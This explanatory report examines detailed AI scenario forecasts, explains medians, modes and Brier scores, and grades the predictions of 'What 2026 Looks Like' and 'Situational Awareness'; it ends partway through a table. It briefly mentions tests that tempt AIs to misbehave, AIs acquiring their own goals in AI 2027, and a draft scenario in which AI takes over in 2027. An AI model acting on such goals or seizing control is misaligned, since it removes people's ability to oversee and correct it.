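# Detailed AI Scenario Forecasts: Their Use in Planning and the Record of Short-Range AI Predictions

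## What a scenario forecast is and how predictions are scored

A scenario forecast is a dated, concrete account of future events that its authors present as likely. In AI, these accounts follow the technology over a few years, often month by month, up to machines that outperform people at almost everything. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), gives predictive accuracy as its goal but acknowledges that it depicts one of many possible futures. Governments, companies and researchers use scenario forecasts to plan, and critics judge the forecasts by their dates. Both groups go wrong when they mistake a scenario forecast for a probability distribution over dates or for a planning scenario that was never meant as a prediction.

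### Stories, distributions and planning scenarios

A probability distribution over dates gives the chance that an event happens in each year and the chance that it never happens. It does not describe how the event would come about, so two people can hold the same distribution while imagining different routes to the event. A scenario forecast describes a route but usually gives only one date for each event, so readers cannot tell from the story alone how confident its authors are.

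Scenario planning means preparing for several contrasting futures without betting on any one of them. It began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons technology, according to the management magazine strategy+business. *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (2023) recounts how the oil company drew on Kahn's method for a long-term planning activity started in 1965. The French executive Pierre Wack developed the method there. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) quotes his complaint that ordinary forecasts tend to fail when companies need them most, ahead of the shifts that make whole strategies obsolete. So Shell wrote scenarios instead of hiring better forecasters, and it seemed to have anticipated the oil crisis of 1973. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021)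 argues that the company also used scenarios to answer arguments about oil from OPEC, the exporters' cartel, and from the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to growth.

A planner can use a scenario forecast without accepting that the scenario is likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends roughly this. (Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and the human authors directed and checked it.) Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, and they do not wait for agreement on its probability. A forecast used this way may do little harm even if its date is wrong. But if a planner prepares for only one vivid scenario, its probability matters because the plan depends on it happening.

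### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, so predicted arrival dates do too. A much stricter version, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. For example, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

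Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive, ideally with a probability for each year. Takeoff is the period between the automation of AI research or coding and superintelligence, which lasts about a year in *AI 2027*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it "fast" if it took minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be extremely rapid growth by historical standards, so readers need to check how a forecaster defines "slow".

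A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare AI systems over time. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43%, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and so many leading models then scored in the high 80s that the results barely distinguished them. Scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training data.

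Partly for this reason, forecasters have come to rely on the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It is often misread as the time the system can work before breaking down.

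Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a company's work. *AI 2027* has AI speeding up progress in AI software by 1.5 times in early 2026, according to its co-author Eli Lifland in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). At that rate a company makes a year's progress in eight months. Forecasters now build models on uplift, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a version that uses it to anchor its dates. But uplift is hard to measure. In a randomised trial that METR ran with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have changed since, but the trial is a good reason to distrust uplift figures based on asking people how much faster they feel.

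### The most likely year and the median year

The mode of a distribution is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. People use "my timeline" for either. Take an invented forecaster who gives AGI the following chances, with smaller ones for each year after 2029:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
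|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 13% | 50% |

The most likely single year is 2027, so that is the mode. The running total reaches 50% only at the end of 2029, so the median is 2029. The forecaster can set a story in 2027 and, without contradiction, think there is an 80% chance that the year will end without AGI. Timelines usually have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive many decades from now.

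The average arrival date is of little use because, as *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out, any probability that AGI never arrives makes it infinite or undefined. Averaging over only the cases in which AGI does arrive leaves out the forecaster's probability that it never will.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a reply to press coverage by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, lists the Guardian and the Independent among the newspapers that compared the group's old most likely year with a newer model's output with median parameters. Part of the delay in their headlines therefore came from the change of statistic. The group concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Running a model once with every input at its median can also give a noticeably different date from the median of many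 runs with varying inputs.

The passage of time alone can also change a forecast. Suppose that 2027 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The remaining 80 points of probability are rescaled to 100%, so 2028 rises from 17% to about 21% and becomes the new mode. The chance of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 50% to 37.5%, which pushes the median to 2030 or later. A forecaster who announces a later date may therefore have learned only that AGI did not arrive in 2027.

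A related error is to build a story step by step and give each step its most likely duration. If a story has four steps in a row, each with a 60% chance of taking 3 months and a 40% chance of taking 12, this method gives a total of one year. But all four steps go that fast only 13% of the time, and the median total is 30 months. A step can finish a few months early at most, but it can finish much later than scheduled.

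### Why a detailed story is improbable as a whole

The same arithmetic applies to events as well as durations. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, and the steps are independent, meaning that learning how one turned out would not change anyone's estimate of the others. Although each step is likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

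Real steps are seldom independent, and the general rule uses conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other nine has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 50% chance. If a single cause makes all ten happen together or not at all, the chance is 80%. Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of the full sequence. For example, rapid AI progress might provoke regulation that blocks the next step, which could bring the chance well below 11%.

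Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, apply the rule to the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They multiply ten conditional estimates, including 60% for finding the algorithms, 16% for getting running costs below $25 an hour, 60% for cheap and capable robots, and 70% for avoiding derailment by war. The product is 0.4%. They wrote the paper for an essay contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%.

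Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, and they name two mistakes that can make it too low. One is to overlook parallel routes to the same result. The other is to use a step's probability as it looks today instead of its probability given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he criticizes the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and put his chance of winning it at 2%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the late stages by imagining Trump as he was in 2015, although a candidate who had survived the early stages would have looked much stronger by then. Trump won the nomination. That one result doesn't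 prove that 2% was unreasonable, but Yudkowsky's explanation is plausible.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their estimates are conditional. They assume, for example, that a world on course for AGI builds chip factories far faster than today's and runs a higher risk of war. They are right about the arithmetic, since replacing all ten of their numbers with 80% still gives a product of only 11%. To get much higher, a critic has to argue that some steps are unnecessary or nearly automatic, which is a question about AI that the multiplication rule cannot settle. The robot step seems the natural one to challenge first, since a world with cheap AI that learns faster than people would have a great deal of engineering labour to devote to robots.

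A scenario forecast differs from such a chain because most of its details are not required for its ending. The exact story can be very improbable while its outcome remains likely, because many other stories have the same outcome. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives the particular goals that the AIs acquire in *AI 2027* a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and adds that any specific guess would have been unlikely. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether readers allow for the improbability of specific details.

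Lifland also explains why a writer cannot simply choose the most likely event at every point. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one extraordinary event is about 52% if the months are independent. A story made entirely of best guesses would therefore be too uneventful to be realistic, but any surprise the writer adds will almost certainly be the wrong one. Lifland thinks that he and his co-authors probably included too few surprises.

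### Calibration, resolution criteria and the Brier score

To score a prediction, people must first agree on whether it came true. Resolution criteria are the written conditions for deciding this, and they specify what has to happen, by what date, and on whose evidence. "AI will transform science by 2030" has no such criteria. "An AI system will score above 90% on MMLU by the end of 2025" is nearly specific enough, but it should also say who runs the test. Making a prediction more precise can also narrow it. Platforms such as Metaculus, where large numbers of people submit probabilities, have to define "AGI" by concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues argue that these narrower targets are easier to reach, and so probably make the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

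Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. If a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen. Nobody can check calibration on a single event, because an outcome given a 20% probability may well occur. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example by answering every question with the average rate at which such events happen, which doesn't separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

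The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines both qualities in one number. For a yes-or-no question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The average over all questions is the score. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Brier's original formula gives twice these values, so published scores are not always comparable.)

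Suppose a forecaster gives 70%, 20% and 90% to three AI milestones, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.81, and their average is 0.31. Although two of the forecasts were sensible, the overconfident 90% makes the average worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by giving every milestone 50%.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's score on average. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% raises it to 0.30. The score is less helpful for rare disasters, because forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score almost the same when the disaster doesn't happen.

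A story without probabilities has no Brier score. Its authors would rightly object if we scored every dated event as a 100% prediction. If 2027 ended without AGI, the invented forecaster above would score 0.04 on "AGI by the end of 2027", while a reader who took the story's date as a certainty would score 1.

### Why forecasts of AGI need intermediate milestones

Sarma and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that nobody could yet assess forecasters' records on predicting AGI, because it had not arrived. Deadlines that have passed allow a partial check, but "AGI by 2027", "AGI by 2028" and "AGI by 2029" all concern the same event, so scoring them separately gives far less information than scoring three unrelated questions. AGI's arrival would provide only one case, and people may dispute whether it has arrived because so many definitions are in use. The older record is discouraging. Stuart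 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, whose work the RAND review cites, examined 95 predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions.

Forecasters can be compared on the milestones along the way, such as benchmark scores, time horizons, computing power, revenue and measured uplift, because there are enough of them and many resolve within a year or two. Accuracy on these milestones is only indirect evidence of accuracy about AGI, since someone may be well calibrated on next year's test scores and badly wrong about a vaguer, more distant event. A milestone helps distinguish rival forecasts only if they disagreed about it. If a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2028 and another who expects it in 2045 both predicted the same benchmark score for 2026, a correct prediction doesn't show whose date is more likely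 to be right.

Forecasts can also affect the outcomes used to score them. Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips became a target for the industry's planning, and Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Similarly, a prediction of enormous AI spending may come true partly because it leads investors to spend.

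## "What 2026 Looks Like": a 2021 scenario whose period has ended

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) appeared nearly sixteen months before ChatGPT and described how AI would develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk and later became the lead author of the sequel, *AI 2027*. With 2026 nearly over, the post appears to be the first detailed AI scenario that readers can check from start to finish.

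### How Kokotajlo wrote it

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending first and arranging events to reach it, as authors usually do. He set a modest standard of realism, which was that he knew of no other story that was as detailed and clearly more plausible. In several places he found a step implausible but kept it because he could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

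The post grew out of a two-day online workshop in June 2021, which he organised with Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts (2021) asked participants to write plausible future histories, criticise the unlikely parts of one another's drafts, and revise.

### The claims compared with events

In the scenario, chatbots arrive in 2022, excitement peaks in 2023 and falls in 2024, and useful assistants appear in 2026. Its main claims compare with events up to early December 2026 as follows.

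| Year | Claim | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are erratic but fun, and people pay for them | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and a paid version in February 2023 | Right |
| 2022 | Models trained on images as well as text make GPT-3 obsolete | GPT-4 followed in March 2023 | Mistimed: slightly early |
| 2022 | Programmers write the first libraries for chaining model calls | LangChain came out in October 2022 | Right |
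| 2023 | Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue repays it within about a year | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion, against training costs above $100 million | Right |
| 2023 | Self-driving cars are not coming soon | Waymo was already selling driverless taxi rides | Wrong |
| 2023 | Almost half of the AI risk community expects a point of no return by 2030 | Nobody defined the community or the point | Too vague |
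| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | The largest models released that year came close | Right |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and growth in chatbot users slows | ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled in about a year | Wrong |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage continued | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs | Major US controls began in October 2022 | Mistimed: late |
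| 2024 | AI-driven propaganda pervades American political news | Some appeared, with no sign of the predicted scale | Wrong |
| 2024 | Kamala Harris wins the presidency | Harris ran and lost to Donald Trump | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero came close in 2022 | Mistimed: late |
| 2025 | Developers gain more from running models longer than from enlarging them | Reasoning models and agents took over | Right |
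| 2025 | Tests that tempt AIs to misbehave give alarming but confusing results | Researchers ran many such tests and argued over them | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | They do | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | More than a billion people use AI | Right, but low |
| 2026 | AI companions play video games with their users and learn new ones monthly | No such product caught on | Wrong |
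| 2026 | Investment booms, but world economic growth does not accelerate | Both happened | Right |
| 2026 | The internet splits into separately censored territories | It did not split in this way | Wrong |
| 2026 | People keep asking chatbots about their feelings, and companies adjust the answers | They do | Right |
| 2026 | Chatbots typically profess pain, pleasure and a wish for political change | Most do not | Wrong |
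| 2026 | Polarised media paralyse Western governments | Nobody could agree on a test | Too vague |

By this count, ten claims were right, three were mistimed, eight were wrong and two were too vague to judge. The totals depend on how the story is divided, since the propaganda plot alone could count as one wrong claim or ten. Still, Kokotajlo clearly did well at predicting how developers would build AI systems and badly at predicting most of what happened around them.

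His best prediction was about chains of model calls, which he named "bureaucracies". If a user asks for a USB stick, one part of the system might search for it, another compare prices, and another buy it. He expected these chains to be barely useful in 2022. He thought models writing notes to themselves would still lapse into gibberish in 2024, and that better training would make the chains work in 2025. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, people had prompted models to reason step by step since early 2022, but extensive training to improve that reasoning appeared only in September 2024. The scenario therefore had the order right and the dates nearly right.

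In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about how he had made the post's predictions. Kokotajlo said he had looked at existing technology and asked what the obvious next step was, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

Kokotajlo's predictions about chips were less accurate. The story has plenty of new factories by 2024, with AI helping a little to design the chips. But few of the factories that opened between 2022 and 2024 could make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had overestimated this, but he denied that he generally overestimated change in the physical world, since he had also predicted no self-driving cars. That is a fair answer, although his prediction about cars was too pessimistic.

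The export-control claim is more accurate than its grade suggests. The story gives no starting date for the chip battle, and a real one was certainly under way in 2024 and has since grown. In late November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) carried a report that Nvidia, which had already stopped selling AI chips to China, had also halted shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Kokotajlo's date was three years too late, but his more serious mistake was the role he gave the game. In the story, developers train language models on Diplomacy and then on other games, and this method produces the assistants of 2026. In reality, developers trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research. Cicero did succeed at Diplomacy, but Kokotajlo recalls that its human opponents did not know they were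 playing a machine and might have exploited it if they had.

General-purpose models eventually learned to play some video games. Cotra recorded that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. Kokotajlo now thinks he should have roughly estimated the costs and revenue. Processing a game's images is expensive, and a chatbot that plays *Minecraft* with its users would bring in little extra revenue.

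The story also leaves out one of the largest developments of 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) notes that AI had proved dozens of theorems by August. In the story, the AIs of 2025 produce mostly plausible-sounding garbage when asked for new ideas, and AI makes no scientific breakthroughs in 2026.

### Propaganda and censorship

Much of the story concerns AI-driven propaganda and censorship, and Kokotajlo got most of this wrong. He expected political campaigns to train models to change people's opinions, and he expected news feeds to steer users away from hateful posts. He predicted that by 2026 the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin would each control a territory of the internet. Mormons would lead a "Christian Coalition" with its own email program, payment system and second-rate AI.

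Elon Musk did buy Twitter, and Trump created the network Truth Social. But neither needed advances in AI to do so, and many left-wing users stayed on Twitter. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". In 2021 he thought many technology companies openly favoured the left in their moderation, and he expected that trend to continue. Instead, some companies became more neutral and others changed sides.

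Collier suggested two further reasons: people seldom change their core political beliefs, and developers find it hard to give a model a political slant because the training data lead most models to similar views. Kokotajlo replied that a competent propagandist would use a slant too slight for outsiders to notice, so the effect might be as large as he had predicted or close to nothing. He may be right about hidden influence, but that doesn't support the claim about a divided internet, because everyone would have noticed the division.

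### How others graded the post

The most systematic evaluation is Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He extracted 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and scored each for correctness and difficulty. The yearly rows of his table show 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong, though the printed totals contain an addition error. The share of claims that were fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*.

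Spicer multiplied each prediction's correctness, scored from 0 to 2, by its difficulty, scored from 1 to 5, and got an average of 3.37. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had averaged 2.50 on the same scale in an earlier study. Spicer acknowledged that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

Scott Alexander was more generous in *Introducing AI 2027*, an April 2025 Astral Codex Ten post about a sequel he had helped to write. Alexander wrote, "He got it all right", and then listed exceptions: the dates for chip controls and Diplomacy, and the rise in propaganda. His list omits the fading excitement and the easing chip shortage, which Spicer had singled out two months earlier as the claims furthest from the truth.

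The graders disagree most clearly about the size of models in 2024. Kokotajlo predicted that nothing substantially bigger would appear that year, and Spicer ranked this claim among his most impressive, along with the figure for computation. Spicer first compared that figure with a model trained on about a fourteenth as much computation, but a reader then pointed him to Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Collier counts the claim about size as a miss because developers did train some bigger models that year. Both can be right, since OpenAI released the much larger GPT-4.5 only in February 2025. The scenario is also inconsistent about size. Its largest models have half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2023 and nothing much bigger appears in 2024, but by 2025 they "already" have trillions.

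Assessments also differ on the prediction about how chatbots would talk about their own feelings. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, counts it as a success, while Kokotajlo calls his prediction partly right and partly wrong. He had expected market pressure to push companies away from chatbots that flatly deny having feelings. Anthropic did move away from such denials, but Collier attributes this to the company's convictions rather than to pressure from customers.

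### Picking out a successful forecaster afterwards

Ten correct claims are weaker evidence than they seem, because the claims were not independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example from American politics. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster thinks each party has an even chance of winning the next presidential election, and has to answer many questions about 2025. A forecaster who guesses one winner and fits every answer to that guess will fail half the time, but will top the rankings far more often than one who gives honest probabilities.

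A scenario has to include such guesses. Kokotajlo wrongly guessed that Harris would win, but the error did little damage because hardly anything else in the story depended on it. He also guessed that bigger and better-trained language models would keep becoming more useful. His predictions of paying customers, huge training budgets, assistants and an investment boom all follow fairly naturally from that guess. His prediction of a shift from enlarging models to running them longer does not, so it deserves more credit.

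It is harder to know whether anyone would still discuss the post if it had failed. Kokotajlo expected critics to judge it with hindsight, and challenged them to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't address selection, because it leaves out the failed scenarios that everyone has forgotten.

There cannot have been many scenarios like "What 2026 Looks Like". AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes two small workshops and no systematic method for choosing an unbiased set of scenarios. One participant posted a story in which AI-generated ideologies cause small civil wars, ruin research and leave technology stagnant for years. Nothing like this has happened, but the story has no dates, so it has not been proved wrong. Paul Christiano's accounts of AI catastrophe, which Kokotajlo took as partial models,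 had no dates either. No other dated, year-by-year AI scenario from 2021 seems to have received a comparable grading, so we don't know how accurate such scenarios usually were.

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he wrote the post, and he has recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic thought at the time that it seemed about right. This early support makes it less likely that the predictions came true by pure luck, but it also means that the post's accuracy may partly reflect a view insiders already shared.

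Nobody knows how common skill is among scenario writers or how much it helps, but an invented example shows how much one success should count as evidence of it. Suppose twenty people write scenarios and two of them have real skill. Each skilled writer has a 30% chance of doing this well, and each of the others has a 5% chance. On average, 0.6 skilled writers and 0.9 lucky ones succeed. A successful writer then has a 40% chance of being skilled, compared with 10% for a writer chosen at random, but luck is still the more likely explanation. If each skilled writer had a 60% chance of success instead, the chance that a successful writer was skilled would be 57%.

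The period may also have favoured anyone who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most groups of forecasters had been too cautious over the previous 18 months. Bold forecasts could still be wrong, though. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast that AI would score 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2%. Kokotajlo's 2021 story was bold about the general direction but often cautious about details, and Spicer thought it underestimated what AI would be able to do.

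### Trust in the later forecasts

Kokotajlo and colleagues list "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed *AI 2027*. When asked how much the 2021 post should raise trust in its sequel, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

Forecasts collected before the results are known avoid the problem of hindsight. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413 entrants, and 8th of the 138 who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That supports the case for skill, at least over a single year. One of his worst answers was on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, where he expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* also predicted progress too early, whereas "What 2026 Looks Like" was somewhat too cautious about capabilities. In *Grading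 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions was about 65% of the forecast pace, and later revised this to about 75%.

The sequel is also a harder forecast because, although it looks fewer years ahead, it covers more technological change, as Kokotajlo told Collier. The 2021 post went from programs that predict text to chatbots, step-by-step reasoning and then agents. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of AIs, continuous learning, new designs and AI that rapidly improves itself. Nardo also worries that what happens with AI increasingly depends on politics, economics and culture, the subjects on which the 2021 post did worst. Forecasters can extrapolate from past growth in computing power, but they have no similar trend for predicting how voters will respond to job losses.

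Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story beyond 2026. In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, he described the unfinished draft, in which AI takes over in 2027 and transformative change far beyond human control follows by about 2029. In 2021, his median date for advanced AI had been around 2029. He suspected that many readers who expected such AI to take more than twenty years had found the published part plausible without noticing where it led. If so, the accuracy of the published part is weak evidence of whether his dates or theirs were better.

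## "Situational Awareness": extrapolating by orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) extended straight lines on graphs to predict what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, whereas Kokotajlo built his 2021 story one year at a time. Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people until the company fired him in April 2024. He published the 165-page essay series that June, drawing on public information, his own ideas and what he called San Francisco gossip. It counts as a scenario forecast because he calls his account the single most likely scenario for the rest of the decade, though he gives no probabilities.

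### Counting factors of ten

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. When factors multiply, their OOMs add, so a 100-fold gain in computing power and a 10-fold gain in efficiency make 3 OOMs, or a thousandfold gain. Aschenbrenner adds OOMs from two sources and also considers a third kind of progress, which he leaves out of the sum.

"Situational Awareness" starts with computing power. For about fifteen years, the computation used to train leading models had grown by roughly half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold. Training GPT-4 took between 3,000 and 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2.

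Better algorithms also let developers reach the same performance with less computation. In image recognition, where researchers had published the most data, this saving grew by about half an OOM a year from 2012 to 2021. Estimates for language models were similar but less certain. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for these savings.

Aschenbrenner calls the third kind "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step, using a web browser or processing a long document. On one set of METR's tasks, the raw GPT-4 model scored 5%. The version OpenAI released scored 20%, and later training and tools brought the same underlying model to nearly 40%.

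| | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs "very likely", 3 "plausible" |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | Raw model to chatbot | Chatbot to agent |

If GPT-4 took three months to train, a company with 5 more OOMs could train an equally good model in about a minute. But Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 includes 3 OOMs of computing power, which he calls only plausible. With the 2 he thinks very likely, the total is 4, and his yearly rates also give 4 over four years. That is a 10,000-fold gain instead of a 100,000-fold one, and slightly smaller than the jump it is supposed to repeat. His rates do give about 5 if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. He starts there in his appendix on computing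 clusters, but uses four years in his main argument.

"Situational Awareness" argues that since a jump of this size took models from the level of a "preschooler" to that of a "smart high schooler", another should produce models that outperform people with PhDs. It also argues that unhobbling should make these models usable as remote workers that can spend weeks on a project. The essay uses "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

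Aschenbrenner also argues that if AGI comes soon, it will probably come this decade, because people should spread their uncertainty over OOMs rather than years. Suppose someone thinks AGI needs between 0 and 16 more OOMs, all amounts equally likely. If progress runs at 1 OOM a year for eight years and then at a quarter of that speed, half the probability falls within the first eight years and the other half is spread over the next 32. He expects such a slowdown by the early 2030s, since spending cannot keep growing faster than the economy and most talented researchers will already be working on AI. On this view, the most likely year can fall in the late 2020s while the median falls later. A planner who accepts this should also expect a long wait if the early 2030s pass without AGI.

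Aschenbrenner also measures takeoff in orders of magnitude (OOMs). At half an OOM a year, algorithms improve by 5 OOMs in a decade. By 2027, he estimates, the industry's chips could generate about a trillion tokens, or word fragments, an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He supposes that half of this capacity runs automated researchers and that they speed up progress tenfold, which would fit the decade's 5 OOMs into one year. He acknowledges that the researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments, but says he finds it hard to imagine that they couldn't use it ten times better than people do. The one-year takeoff depends on this intuition.

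### From computation to a named level of ability

Researchers can estimate computing power and algorithmic efficiency, but they have no comparable way to measure the gap in ability between a high-school student and an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner calls his comparison of AI models with schoolchildren "highly imperfect", but the date he forecasts depends on it.

The labels depend on which ability is being compared. GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph about the American Civil War but could barely count to five, which is nearly the reverse of what a preschooler can do. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on exams but could not work on a school project for a week.

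Aschenbrenner remarks that AI is developing at about three times the speed of a child, which can be tested by assigning ages to the models. If GPT-2, the preschooler, is 4 and GPT-4, the high school student, is 17, AI aged 13 years in four. Another four years would make it 30, which sounds about right for an expert. But the same rate puts the models of 2015 at nine years before birth and those of 2031 at 43, by which time Aschenbrenner already expects superintelligence. Adults don't keep getting cleverer at the rate children do, so the comparison stops being meaningful at the ages the forecast depends on.

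He has much better evidence that computation raises test scores. Models went from about 5% to 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems, within a year of its release, and professional forecasters had expected far less. OpenAI also found a steady trend in performance on coding problems across a millionfold range of computation. These results link computation to a score, but in 2024 nobody knew which score would mean that a model could do a researcher's job. METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people, later gave forecasters a somewhat better link between scores and real work. Within two months of publication, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny.

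Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall. He bet that they would find new methods, and suggested that a little reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might teach models to plan and correct their own mistakes. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later. His suggestion may be the essay's best technical prediction, although he had only recently left OpenAI and may have known where its research was heading. But his count of orders of magnitude omitted this kind of improvement, which has produced a good deal of the progress since then.

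### The dated claims and their grades

Aschenbrenner extrapolated AI revenue and the size of training clusters in the same way. OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in six months. He assumed it would reach $10 billion by early 2025 and, by continuing the doubling, projected that a large technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. That date is slightly early, since a tenfold rise at that rate takes 20 months, until autumn 2026. He projected that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years.

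*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) graded eight predictions in June 2026. "On track" means the evidence fits the predicted course, and "wrong" means it contradicts the prediction as stated. "Open" means the evidence is mixed and the deadline has not passed, and "pending" means the prediction is too distant for any evidence to bear on it. Edison read ambiguous claims as a careful reader would have in 2024. The table adds some claims that Edison did not grade separately.

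| Claim | Date in the essay | Edison's grade, June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | On track | Right for many graduates |
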